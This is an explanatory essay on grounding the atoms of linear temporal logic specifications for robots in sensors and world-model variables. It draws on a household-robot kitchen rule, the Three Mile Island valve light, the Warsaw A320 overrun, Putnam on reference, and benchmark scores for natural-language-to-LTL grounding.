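# Grounding the atomic propositions of formal specifications in world-model variables

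## Atoms, truth values and world models

A formal specification states a requirement in a logical language, precisely enough for a program to check whether a system meets it. Engineers have long written such specifications for hardware and software, and roboticists now use them for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Every specification is built from atomic propositions, or atoms, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". An atom is true or false at each moment, and the logic does not divide it into smaller statements.

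Once each atom has a truth value, the logic determines the truth value of the whole formula. The logic does not supply the atoms' own truth values, so someone has to link each atom to something a system can compute, such as a position on a map, the output of a person detector, or a field in a database. This link is the atom's binding, and making it is called grounding. A specification is faithful if it is true in exactly the situations in which the system meets the original requirement. Correct logic does not guarantee faithfulness, because an atom may be bound to a quantity other than the one its author intended.

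### Requirements over time

Most requirements concern stretches of time, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard tool for them. LTL formulas apply to a trace, which is a sequence of sets that each contain the atoms true at one step. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe a robot moving through a floor plan with a lab, a kitchen and a meeting room. Its trace begins {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}, {room, wifi}. At the first step, the robot is at the charger in the lab, within range of the wifi router. Any atom not in a step's set is false at that step.

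To the familiar "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), LTL adds operators that range over the trace:

- G, "always". G wifi requires the robot to stay within wifi range at every step.
- F, "eventually". F charging requires the robot to reach the charging station at some step.
- U, "until". ¬stack U empty requires the robot not to stack the mug until it has emptied it.

The mug example comes from Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023), *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators*. The formula φ U ψ holds only if ψ becomes true at some point, so a robot that never stacks or empties the mug breaks the rule. Another operator, X, refers to the next step.

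Tumova and colleagues write the instruction to avoid an epoxy floor as ¬G epoxy, which a robot satisfies by being off the epoxy at a single step. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy, which requires the robot to stay off the epoxy at every step. Anyone who knows LTL can catch this mistake without having seen the building, but they would miss a mistake about what "epoxy" refers to on the robot's map.

### The kitchen rule and the labelling function

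Take a household robot and the rule "never enter the kitchen while a person is there". In LTL it becomes

G ¬(robot_in_kitchen ∧ person_in_kitchen),

that is, at no step are both atoms true. To check this before the robot moves, an engineer needs a world model: a representation of the world over which to evaluate the formula. It may be a hand-drawn map, a state machine, or a model that a neural network has learned from data. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robot planning, Quartey (2026) asks somewhat more of a world model, namely that it predict the changes relevant to the task and account for the actions that cause them.

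The example world model has one robot, one person and two rooms, which makes four states. The last column of the table gives the labelling function L: S → 2^AP, which assigns to each state the set of atoms true in it. Here S is the set of states, AP is the set of atoms, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP.

| State | Robot | Person | L(state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | hall | hall | ∅ |
| s1 | kitchen | hall | {robot_in_kitchen} |
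| s2 | hall | kitchen | {person_in_kitchen} |
| s3 | kitchen | kitchen | {robot_in_kitchen, person_in_kitchen} |

Suppose that the robot and the person never move at the same time, that the robot's controller keeps it out of the kitchen whenever the person is there, and that the person walks about freely. Then there is no transition from s2 to s3, but there is one from s1 to s3, because the person can enter while the robot is inside. The checker returns the path s0, s1, s3 as a counterexample, since its trace ends with both atoms true. If the engineer adds a door that locks while the robot is inside, no path leads to s3 and the rule holds.

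The counterexample also shows that the formula differs from the sentence, because the person came in when the robot was already in the kitchen. Translators commonly render "enter" as "be in". *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) turns "never enter parking lot 2" into G ¬parking_lot_2, with an atom that holds when the robot is at that location. The difference is harmless for a parking lot, provided the robot starts outside, but it matters for a shared kitchen. A literal version would constrain only the moment the robot crosses into the kitchen: G((¬robot_in_kitchen ∧ X robot_in_kitchen) → X ¬person_in_kitchen). The right choice depends on why the householder wants the rule. If the worry is a hot pan on a moving arm, the stricter "be in" formula is probably right.

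The kitchen formula has the form G Φ, where Φ contains no temporal operator, so it is an invariant. *Linear-Time Properties*, a set of lecture slides by Katoen (2007), describes how to check an invariant with a graph search that visits every reachable state s and tests whether the label L(s) makes Φ true. The running time is proportional to the number of reachable states and transitions. The search uses only L(s) and the transitions out of s, and does not directly use the geometry of the room or the identity of the person.

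*Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) makes the same point with a beverage machine whose states are pay, select, soda and beer. The atoms paid and drink are enough to check that the machine delivers a drink only after receiving a coin. The states soda and beer then have the same label, {paid, drink}, so no formula over these atoms can tell them apart. The book also compares two machines. One picks the drink at random, and the other has a button for each drink and blocks one of them at random after each coin. With atoms for paying, soda and beer, the two machines produce the same traces, so they satisfy exactly the same requirements on traces. The check cannot detect anything that L leaves out, which is also why a proof still goes through when an atom tracks the wrong thing.

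### What the kitchen rule leaves open

Binding the atoms was trivial in the four-state model because the modeller declared which room each party was in. For a real flat, the modeller has to make several decisions before either atom has a truth value.

- **The region.** Some polygon on some map has to count as the kitchen. In an open-plan flat there may be no wall to draw it along, and the doorway has to fall on one side.
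- **The robot point.** Navigation software usually tracks one point, often the centre of the base. With that point in the hall, the robot's arm can still be over the stove.
- **The signal for "person".** A camera detector, a motion sensor and a counter on the door will disagree about a child under the table or someone standing still. A detection also ages, and somebody must decide how long it stays valid.
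- **The step.** Tumova and colleagues list several ways to cut a continuous movement into a trace: a new entry whenever the label changes, one for each map cell the robot crosses, or one every Δt. With a long Δt, a person who crosses the kitchen between two samples leaves no mark on the trace.

The last item affects the formula's verdict even if both atoms have perfect bindings at every instant.

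*Principles of Model Checking* has the modeller choose atoms according to the property of interest, while Schön and colleagues make the choice depend on what the system can observe and do. These criteria hardly conflict for a beverage machine modelled on paper, but they do in the flat, where the rule is about people and the robot may have only a motion sensor. Much of the trouble with grounding starts when an engineer keeps the name that the requirement suggests and attaches it to whatever signal is available.

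### From a sentence to a checked formula

Few people write LTL, so much research aims to translate ordinary sentences into it automatically, now mostly with language models. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such translators, separates four steps: lifting, translation, grounding and verification. According to the paper, earlier work often conflates these terms. The kitchen sentence can go through all four steps.

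**Lifting** replaces the phrases that stand for atoms with placeholders. "Never enter the kitchen while a person is there" becomes "never prop1 while prop2", with a record that prop1 stands for "enter the kitchen" and prop2 for "a person is there". Lifting lets a translator be reused across domains because, as *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) notes, the logical statements are the same across domains while the definition of the atoms can vary substantially. For example, a translator that has learned "never … while …" in a warehouse can apply it in a flat.

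Translation turns the lifted sentence into a lifted formula, G ¬(prop1 ∧ prop2). At this stage the formula has a logical structure, but its propositions have no assigned meaning, so it could equally express a rule about two trains on one track.

**Grounding** then replaces each placeholder with an atom from the system's signature, which declares its types, predicates and named constants. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) defines this step as a function from placeholders to the atoms that the signature allows, each a predicate applied to constants of the right types. Suppose the robot's signature has the type room, the constants kitchen and hall, and the predicates robot_in(room) and person_in(room). Then prop1 maps to robot_in(kitchen) and prop2 to person_in(kitchen), the two atoms of the kitchen formula in longer notation.

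Even this simple example has two problems. The phrase "a person is there" leaves out the place that "there" refers to, so whoever grounds prop2 needs the whole sentence. Also, "a person" doesn't refer to a specific individual. If the signature had in(agent, room) with the constants robot1, anna and ben, no single atom would match the phrase. The formula would have to be in(anna, kitchen) ∨ in(ben, kitchen), where ∨ means "or", and the rule would not cover visitors.

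**Verification** evaluates the grounded formula on a recorded trace, or on a state machine with a labelling function such as the one in the table. It cannot begin before grounding, because the labelling function L does not include placeholders. The formula that Tumova and colleagues write for their robot has a small instance of this problem, since their set of atoms includes charger but the formula requires the robot to visit recharge repeatedly. A human reader immediately connects the two, but a program needs someone to declare the link. That declaration is a substantive claim, because a robot can stand at the charger without charging.

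Some translators combine the steps. Schön and colleagues have a classifier answer multiple-choice questions about the instruction (must the robot avoid a place, and if so which?) and insert the answers into ready-made formula patterns, with no lifted formula in between. Distinguishing the steps still helps locate errors. In benchmark tests by English and colleagues, for instance, existing systems did well at lifting and translation but much worse at grounding.

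### Two senses of grounding

In the four-step scheme, grounding ends when prop2 has become person_in(kitchen). English and colleagues define the target of grounding in their benchmark as a "condition", a uniquely named Boolean variable that appears on a trace. The definition doesn't cover how the variable gets its value in a physical kitchen, which is what roboticists often mean by "grounding". Quartey defines a grounded predicate as a true-or-false function of the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, with an evaluator that connects it to geometry, sensor data or some other estimate of that state.

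"Grounding" covers both matching a phrase to a symbol and tying a symbol to the world. *Robot Navigation in Unseen Spaces using an Abstract Map* (2020) distinguishes social grounding, which links shared symbols such as words to a robot's internal concepts, from physical grounding, which links those concepts to the real world. In *Symbol Grounding via Chaining of Morphisms* (2017), the two links form a chain from language to logic and from logic to perception or action. *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (Hsiung, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) describes the labelling function L as the inverse of grounding. This is loose, but it captures the directions, since grounding in the paper's sense goes from nouns and adjectives to objects, while L goes from states to symbols.

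The two links can fail independently. A translator might map "there" to the hall when the speaker meant the kitchen, and then even the best person detector will monitor the wrong room. Or the translator might correctly choose person_in(kitchen), but the camera that supplies its value points at the corridor. Scoring only the choice of symbol would miss the second error, and testing only the detector would miss the first. Quartey therefore treats a plan that is "correct by construction" as correct only relative to its specification, its grounding and its model of the robot's actions.

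### What an atom can be bound to

If Ben is crouching behind the kitchen counter when the robot arrives at the door, whether person_in_kitchen is true at that step depends on how the atom is defined.

An atom may be bound to a hand-written state variable, as in the four-state model or a textbook atom like "x is smaller than 200". Inside the model such a binding is exact, because the modeller defined both the atom and the variable. It remains an open question whether anything updates the variable when Ben comes home.

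An atom may be grounded in a map region. Pan and colleagues bind each atom to a constraint on the robot's state x, so that atom p holds exactly when g(x) ≤ 0 for some function g. For robot_in_kitchen, g could be the distance from the robot's tracked point to the kitchen boundary, counted as negative inside. The same method works for a person such as Ben only if something estimates his position. If the estimate comes from the phone in his pocket, the atom's truth value depends on where the phone is.

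Atoms about people are most likely to be bound to a detector's output, which makes the usual convention of formal planning hazardous. Planners treat any fact missing from the state description as false, and Quartey warns against confusing this with incomplete perception, since failing to detect an object is no evidence that it does not exist. If the camera misses Ben behind the counter, person_in_kitchen is set to false and the formula allows the robot to enter. This error is dangerous because the rule restrains the robot only when the atom is true.

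The atom could also be tied to a data field, such as an "away" flag in the smart-home system or a calendar entry that has Ben at the office until six. The program can read such a field without error, but a value that was accurate this morning may now be out of date.

Finally, the atom may depend on a hidden variable of a learned world model. Such a model typically represents the state of the flat as a long list of learned numbers with no assigned meanings, and no entry stands for "a person is in the kitchen". Someone has to find a function of those numbers that gives the atom's truth value, usually by training a second, small model on labelled examples. If the world model has learned to predict camera images and Ben has been out of view since it started running, the numbers may contain no information about him for such a function to use.

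## Why a proof cannot detect a wrongly bound atom

The truth of a formula containing the atom person_in_kitchen depends on whether that atom is true or false at each step, not on whether a map polygon, a camera or a calendar entry decides it. In LTL, a trace w gives a set of atoms wᵢ for each step i, and an atom p is true at step i exactly when p belongs to wᵢ. Every longer formula gets its truth value from the truth values of its parts, at the same step or at later ones. Two traces with the same atoms at the same steps therefore satisfy the same formulas, even if one comes from a kitchen and the other from a railway junction.

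Let L be the labelling that the system computes, and L* the labelling that the householder has in mind, on which person_in_kitchen is true exactly when a person is in the kitchen. A model checker that verifies the rule φ proves that the trace L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) … satisfies φ for every path s₀ s₁ s₂ … through the model. The householder wants the same result for L*, which requires the further premise that L and L* agree at least wherever a disagreement would change the truth of φ. The checker cannot confirm that premise because L* is not part of its input.

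If an engineer renames person_in_kitchen to stove_is_on throughout the model and the formula, the checker visits the same states and returns the same verdict. The proof holds for any quantity that changes over time only in the ways the model allows for that atom.

### A person who sits still

Suppose the only sensor in the kitchen is a motion sensor that responds to body heat, so the robot does not trigger it. The engineer binds person_in_kitchen to "the sensor has registered motion in the last 30 seconds". Ben walks in, sits down with a book and stays still from the fifth second on. The trace has one step every 20 seconds.

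| Step | Time | Ben in the kitchen | Seconds since last motion | person_in_kitchen, as bound | robot_in_kitchen | ¬(robot_in_kitchen ∧ person_in_kitchen) | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | yes | 0 | true | false | true | yes |
| 1 | 20 s | yes | 15 | true | false | true | yes |
| 2 | 40 s | yes | 35 | false | false | true | yes |
| 3 | 60 s | yes | 55 | false | true | true | **no** |
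| 4 | 80 s | yes | 75 | false | true | true | **no** |

The formula inside the G is true at all five steps, so the kitchen rule is true on this trace, even though the robot has been in the kitchen with Ben since step 3.

A proof made beforehand would not have helped. In the four-state model, the rule held once the engineer had added a door that locks while the robot is inside. With that lock installed in this flat, the robot enters the kitchen at step 3, which its controller treats as empty, and the door locks with Ben inside. If he then stands up, the sensor fires, both atoms are true, and the monitor reports a violation that the proof had ruled out. This report is the first sign of trouble, and it appears only if Ben moves.

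The binding can also fail the other way. For up to 30 seconds after Ben leaves, the atom stays true and the robot waits outside an empty kitchen. This wastes time but does not break the rule. Which error is harmless, however, depends on where the atom appears in the formula.

### Requirements are about the environment

Software engineers met this problem long before anyone translated English into LTL. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, starts from a distinction between the machine, which is the computer and its program, and the environment in which people install it. A requirement R is a condition on the environment. A specification S is a condition on the events and states that machine and environment share, such as a sensor reading or a motor switch. To connect them one needs E, a description of how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. The developers' task is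 to find an S for which

E, S ⊢ R

holds, that is, R follows from E and S by reasoning alone. Jackson insists that this is an entailment. The implication E ∧ S ⇒ R would be one more claim about the environment, which might be false. With an entailment, every factual claim about the world has to be in E, where someone can dispute it.

In Jackson's example, the customer wants a lift to stop at the floor, but the machine has access only to a motor switch and a sensor. Two facts about the shaft connect these to the requirement: a rising car turns the sensor on 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off. So S can be "when the sensor comes on, switch the motor off", and the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a fitter mounts the sensor three inches too low, the program still satisfies S and the derivation is still valid, but the car stops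 3.25 inches below the floor, leaving a step that passengers can trip on.

The kitchen rule has the same form. R is that the robot is never in the kitchen while a person is there. S is that the controller keeps the robot out if the sensor has registered motion in the last 30 seconds, and locks the door while the robot is inside. E is that a locked door keeps people out and that anyone in the kitchen moves at least once every 30 seconds. To derive R, suppose the robot and a person are in the kitchen together. The door has been locked since the robot went in, so the person was already there. By E, that person had moved in the 30 seconds before the robot went in, so by S the controller would have kept the robot out, a contradiction. The derivation is valid, but E is false because Ben can read his book in the kitchen for more than 30 seconds without moving.

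Jackson developed this framework with Pamela Zave, who sums it up by saying that only the environment matters for requirements. The four-variable model, a related scheme by David Parnas and colleagues, separates the environmental quantities that a system should monitor or control from the input and output variables that represent them in the software.

The links between the two sides are easy to leave out because they look trivial once written down. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde writes them out for a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is that the brake comes off when the engine speed rises, and the specification is that the variable handBrakeCtrl is "off" when motor.Regime is "up". Deriving the requirement from the specification means assuming that motor.Regime is "up" exactly when the engine speed is really rising, and that handBrakeCtrl is "off" exactly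 when the brake is really released. This report calls these assumptions bindings.

A further assumption, that a rising engine speed means the driver wants to set off, is false. On a hot day the air conditioning raises the engine speed, and the brake comes off before the driver wants to set off. Van Lamsweerde finds this by negating each assumption in turn and looking for conditions that would make the negation true.

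### Ground terms and designations

Someone has to decide what the words in E and R refer to. Jackson calls the basic ones ground terms. To describe a family, for example, "male", "female" and "parent" are enough, since "uncle" and "second cousin" can be defined from them. A ground term must name something that people can recognise reliably, and not every common word does. "Flight" is a poor ground term for an airline system because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether one flight can use different planes for its two legs or two planes at once on a busy shuttle. Jackson therefore takes planes, take-offs and landings as the ground terms and defines a "trip" as a take-off together with the next landing of the same plane.

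Each ground term gets a designation, which pairs the formal symbol with an informal rule for recognising the thing in the world:

Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y.

The recognition rule "x is the mother of y" leaves unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count, and "natural mother" leaves surrogacy unclear. Even "genetic mother" could fail if a child someday inherits genes from two women. Jackson accepts this imprecision because a recognition rule only has to be good enough for the world in which the system will operate. For example, "b is a bird" is precise enough for a children's zoo but not for research on evolution.

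The distinction between designations and definitions matters for atoms. In Jackson's warehouse example, the expected stock of widgets is defined as the sum of all recorded deliveries and withdrawals, while the actual stock is designated as the number of widgets in the warehouse. Their equality is then an assertion that theft would make false.

In the kitchen example, person_in_kitchen would get a designation such as "some part of a living person's body is inside the kitchen walls or the doorway". A separate symbol, motion_30, would be defined from the sensor's output, and the engineer would have to assert that the two always agree, which few would be willing to do. Instead, engineers usually name the sensor variable person_in_kitchen. That leaves only one symbol, so no one writes the assertion down or asks whether it is true.

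According to Jackson, readers of a document without designations guess a term's meaning from its name, and when a statement looks false, they change their guess instead of criticizing the statement. Someone who hears that the robot drove in on Ben while the rule held might conclude that "person" meant "moving person".

Since recognition rules are imperfect, every formal description has some error in its fit to the world. According to Jackson, this error limits how accurate the claim that a system meets its requirements can be. That is slightly too strong, because a wrong atom does not always matter. For example, if the motion sensor fails only while the robot is charging in the hall, the verdict on the kitchen rule is still correct. But a proof cannot show that the errors are harmless in this way, so Jackson's limit is the right assumption until someone has checked.

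### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened, as it should, when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, it should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

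The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications, and the plant lost coolant for more than two hours. The light was one of several causes. The operators also cut back the emergency water supply, and the commission concluded that if they had not, the core would have escaped damage despite the open valve.

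The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also reports that the light was installed because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. The light was meant to reveal a stuck valve, but it was wrong in exactly that case, because the command it showed differs from the valve's position only when the valve does not move as commanded. Operators also had a temperature reading from the pipe behind the relief valve, and plant procedures required them to close a backup valve if it exceeded 130°F. The temperature had been well above that for weeks, and nobody had closed the backup valve.

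Jackson writes the requirement as IndicateValveShut(v, t) ⇔ ValveShut(v, t), meaning that the indicator for valve v shows "shut" at time t if and only if the valve is shut at that time. But the light tracked the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve. In Jackson's view the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written a designation for ValveShut. That is an inference, since the commission's findings do not record what the designers thought the light would show. The designers may have known about the difference and accepted it, in which case a written designation would still have made clear to the operators what the light meant.

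### "On the ground" at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and struck an embankment 90 metres beyond it. One of the pilots and a passenger died. The aircraft had three ways to slow down: spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Deploying the spoilers fully or reversing thrust in the air could be catastrophic, so both systems were locked until the aircraft was "on the ground". An A320 has no sensor for that as such. Its computers inferred it from the struts of the two main landing gears, which compress under weight, and from the speed of the wheels:

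- the spoilers required both main struts to be compressed, with a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or a wheel speed above 72 knots at both main gears;
- the reversers required both main struts to be compressed;
- the wheel brakes, in their normal mode, ignored the struts and required the wheels of both main gears to turn at 80 per cent of a computed reference speed.

One phrase thus had three bindings on the same aircraft. On that day all three stayed false after the pilots believed they had landed. Warned of sudden wind changes, the pilots came in about 20 knots faster than usual, with a strong tailwind, and banked right against a crosswind. The *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, annotated passages from the Polish investigators' report, state that the right main gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway and the left one nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between,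 the pilot pressed the brakes and nothing happened. The left strut had not compressed "to the extent understood by the aircraft computer as the actual landing". When it did, 1,275 metres of runway remained, and the wheel brakes took about another four seconds to work. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

Strut compression is a proxy for contact with the ground, and it works when the wings have stopped carrying the aircraft. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 149 knots the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3. The two struts need 6.3 tonnes each, or 12.6 in total, so even a level landing would have delayed braking by about four seconds. According to Leyman, the alternative test, wheel speed, also failed because the tyres were sliding on a film of water and did not spin up.

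Leyman calculates that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop and had 2,830. If the binding had accepted one main gear plus the nose gear as "on the ground", with no other change, the stopping distance would have fallen to 2,745 metres and the accident would not have happened. A dry enough runway or an approach speed within the airline's limits would also have prevented it. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and added that the design of the aircraft had limited the use of the brakes. Still, the interlock worked as designed throughout the nine seconds, keeping the spoilers and reversers shut whenever its "on the ground" proposition was false.

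Later accounts differ on the logic. Leyman gives the alternative condition as one main wheel on the ground plus a wheel speed of 72 knots. Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson, traces the accident to the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This explains the wheel brakes but omits the struts, which kept the reversers locked. A repair to the binding would therefore differ slightly depending on which account it followed.

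### Kinds of wrong binding

The two accidents and the kitchen example show different ways an atom's meaning can fail to match its signal. The list below covers the common ones.

| Kind | Atom as intended | What decides its value | When they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | a person is in the kitchen | motion in the last 30 seconds | Ben sits still |
| Command instead of effect | the valve is shut | the signal to shut it has gone out | the valve sticks |
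| Wrong individual | Anna is out | Anna's phone is out of range | Ben has borrowed her phone |
| Wrong boundary | the robot is in the kitchen | the centre of its base is inside a polygon | its arm reaches over the stove |
| Out-of-date value | Ben is at the office | this morning's calendar entry | he came home at noon |
| Wrong unit or frame | the aircraft is slow enough to stop | its speed through the air | there is a tailwind |

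In the tailwind case, at Warsaw, the aircraft touched down at about 152 knots airspeed and 170 knots ground speed. The runway length needed to stop depends on ground speed.

These kinds of error overlap, but it is useful to tell them apart because their repairs differ. The motion sensor, for example, is a poor proxy while Ben sits still and supplies an out-of-date value for half a minute after he leaves. An atom bound to a command needs a sensor that detects whether the command took effect, such as a switch that the valve presses when it closes. Unit errors are the easiest to catch, since a program can reject a comparison between feet and metres if both variables include their units.

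Software alone may not be able to fix an atom bound to the wrong individual. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The requirement is easy to formalise, but buttons and floor sensors cannot identify who made a request or who got out, so no program can meet it without new equipment.

### Why more sentences do not fix the reference

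Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argues that no number of sentences can fix what words refer to. If he is right, an engineer cannot fix what an atom refers to by adding axioms, for example that a person is in at most one room at a time, or that the stove is in the kitchen. Putnam was arguing against the idea that words have determinate links to a world independent of our theories.

One version uses a permutation. Suppose all your sentences are true on some interpretation, and you shuffle its objects, for example by swapping the kitchen with the hall and the stove with the coat stand. If each name now refers to the swapped object, and each predicate holds of the swapped objects exactly when it held of the originals, every sentence keeps its truth value. "Kitchen" now refers to the hall, and "is in" stands for an odd relation that links the robot to the hall exactly when the robot is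 in the kitchen.

Putnam argues that observations don't remove the difficulty. Any consistent theory that agrees with everything people will ever observe has a model that matches those observations and makes the whole theory true, but interprets the remaining terms in an unintended way. In the same way, a labelling of atoms can satisfy every axiom and pass every test so far, yet give the wrong value at the next untested step. In practice, a network that learns its atoms from a formula alone can make a similar error by swapping the meanings of two atoms.

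A natural reply is that "person" refers to people because people cause us to use the word. Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", because its key word, "causes", needs an interpretation like any other. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) objects that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. A causal constraint requires the interpretation to conform to the causal facts, not merely to make a sentence about them true. Lewis credits Michael Devitt with making this point for causal theories, but prefers a different constraint, on which words refer by default to natural classes of things rather than gerrymandered ones. Putnam's own solution is that the use of a language already fixes its interpretation, so there was never a gap to close. A model in which "cat" refers to dogs is unintended because that isn't how we use "cat".

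This section doesn't need to settle the dispute over realism, because both replies place reference outside the list of sentences, and both apply to atoms. Causal connections determine what an atom tracks in the running system. A code comment may describe person_in_kitchen as detecting people, but its cable leads to a motion sensor, so it tracks motion. The householder's use of the word "person" determines what the atom should track, and that use includes Ben when he is sitting in his chair.

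Axioms can sometimes reveal a wrong binding. Putnam's swap works only if every other term changes to match, and in a flat with several sensors the other atoms keep their bindings. Suppose Ben lives alone, and every room has a motion sensor with the same 30-second rule. When he walks from the kitchen to the bedroom, both rooms briefly count as occupied. This violates the axiom that a person is in at most one room, so the engineer learns that a binding is wrong. While he sits still, the axiom holds and the error goes undetected. Lewis makes a similar point about names. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, but only because "murder" and the other words in the description already refer to something.

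### Is this merely a wrong specification?

A sceptic could answer that this problem is not new. If person_in_kitchen means recent motion, then the engineer specified "keep away from recent motion" and the system did so. The specification was wrong, and engineers have always known that a proof of the wrong specification is worthless. Jackson would partly agree, since he classes such failures as errors in requirements.

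The description is fair for the formula and its bindings taken together, but people usually review, compare and approve the formula without the bindings. A careful expert would write G ¬(robot_in_kitchen ∧ person_in_kitchen) for the requirement in its "be in" reading, so comparing the formula with the expert's version would reveal no fault. Calling the formula wrong leads the engineer to revise the logic, when the repair is a better sensor or a weaker promise to the householder.

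A binding can also become wrong when nobody has edited anything. If the family moves an armchair into the kitchen, people start sitting still there, and a specification that was adequate for years no longer is. Writing E out helps because the armchair then makes a specific line false, whereas otherwise the change affects no document that anyone would think to reread.

One way to make the error detectable by a proof is to add the sensor to the world model. The modeller keeps person_in_kitchen for the person's actual location, adds motion_30 as a separate atom, and allows the modelled person to sit still. The controller reacts to motion_30, while the rule uses person_in_kitchen. A model checker will then return the path on which Ben sits down, motion_30 becomes false and the robot comes in. But the checker compares two atoms within the model, where the modeller has declared the person's location.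 It would miss any case the modeller left out, such as a sensor that somebody has turned to face the wall.

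## Matching phrases to a system's declared vocabulary

The engineer had already picked the atom person_in_kitchen for the phrase "a person is there" when the trouble with the motion sensor began. That choice is easy in a two-room flat, but a warehouse system can have hundreds of atoms, and the people who write its requirements seldom know the names its programmers chose. A program that translates the requirements has to find the right name for each phrase.

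### Typed atoms

English and colleagues write a signature as a triple S = ⟨T, P, C⟩ of types, predicates and constants. Every constant has a type, and every predicate takes a fixed number of arguments of fixed types. Their signature for a simulated warehouse robot contains:

- two types, Item and Location;
- five predicates, deliver(Item, Location), pickup(Item), search(Item), get_help() and idle();
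- 82 constants, namely 80 items from aeroplane to zebra and the locations shelf and loading_dock.

The types rule out some combinations: deliver(bench, loading_dock) is an atom, but deliver(loading_dock, bench) is not. The predicate deliver yields 80 × 2 = 160 atoms, pickup and search yield 80 each, and get_help and idle are atoms by themselves, which makes 322 in all. If P_S stands for this set, the grounding function for a requirement with k placeholders is

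g_S: {prop1, …, propk} → P_S.

One requirement in the warehouse data is that at every moment the robot must drop off the long chair at the loading dock, wait, or look for "the glass for alcoholic beverage". Lifting and translating this requirement gives G(prop1 ∨ prop2 ∨ prop3). The reference grounding maps prop1 to deliver(bench, loading_dock), prop2 to idle and prop3 to search(wine_glass).

The sentence contains the word "chair" but not "bench". Since the signature also has a constant chair, deliver(chair, loading_dock) is an equally well-formed atom, so no type check can reject it. A robot with that formula could deliver a chair, leave the bench where it is, and pass verification.

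### Predicate first, then arguments

GinSign, the grounding system of English and colleagues, divides the choice into smaller ones. A single small language model (BERT, which labels text instead of writing it) makes all of them. Its input is the phrase together with a list of candidate names, and its output is the position of one name on the list. For the long chair, the system works as follows:

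1. It lists the five predicates, and the model selects deliver.
2. It looks up deliver in the signature, which requires an Item and then a Location, and drops every constant of the wrong type from each argument's list.
3. It lists the items, from which the model selects bench, and then the two locations, from which the model selects loading_dock.

The model reads at most 20 candidates at a time, so the system splits the 80 items into four groups of 20. The model selects one item from each group, then chooses among those four.

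Choosing the predicate and its arguments in separate steps reduces the number of options. A program that chose among whole atoms would face 322 options, while GinSign considers 5 + 80 + 2 = 87 names for this phrase. In general, the number of atoms is the sum, over all predicates, of the product of the sizes of their argument lists, whereas the stepwise search adds the sizes. A predicate with three arguments and 80 candidates for each would have 512,000 atoms but only 240 argument names to consider. The drawback is that a wrong predicate makes the atom wrong, no matter how well the model chooses the arguments.

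Because the candidates are part of the input, an engineer can use the same trained model for another system by supplying that system's signature. A conventional classifier would need retraining because it has one fixed output for each label.

### Scoring the logic and the bindings

English and colleagues tested GinSign on VLTL-Bench, their earlier benchmark of about 22,000 sentences from three simulated domains: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. A program generated the sentences from 43 templates. It put randomly drawn atoms into a formula, then wrote a sentence by replacing each atom with one of several English phrasings. The team then used GPT-4o to filter out nonsensical sentences. Each entry has the correct result of every translation step, one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

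The benchmark supports two scores. Logical equivalence compares the lifted formulas, so G(prop1 → F prop2) counts as correct whatever the placeholders stand for. Grounded logical equivalence also requires every placeholder to map to the right atom. The table gives both scores as percentages, in that order.

| Translator | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL | 98.7 / 60.1 | 95.0 / 54.4 | 99.0 / 46.2 |
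| Lang2LTL | 100 / 73.6 | 100 / 59.0 | 100 / 38.8 |
| GinSign | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 93.4 | 100 / 95.0 |

The three systems perform almost equally well when judged on logic alone. Lang2LTL, a translator for robot commands, got the logic of every warehouse sentence right, but more than 60% of its finished formulas referred to the wrong thing. NL2TL has no grounding step, so English and colleagues paired it with a language model prompted to do the grounding.

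The traces provide another test. Suppose the requirement is never to pick up the bench, and the translator writes G ¬pickup(chair). On the satisfying trace the robot picks up neither, so the wrong formula holds, as it should. On the violating trace the robot picks up the bench but not the chair, so the wrong formula still holds, which reveals the error. A prohibition with the wrong atom holds on any trace where that atom is false, so examples of good behaviour alone would rarely expose the mistake. In the warehouse, about 71% of NL2TL's formulas evaluated correctly on the satisfying trace and 75% on the violating one, but only 46% on both.

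### Matching by similarity and by prompt

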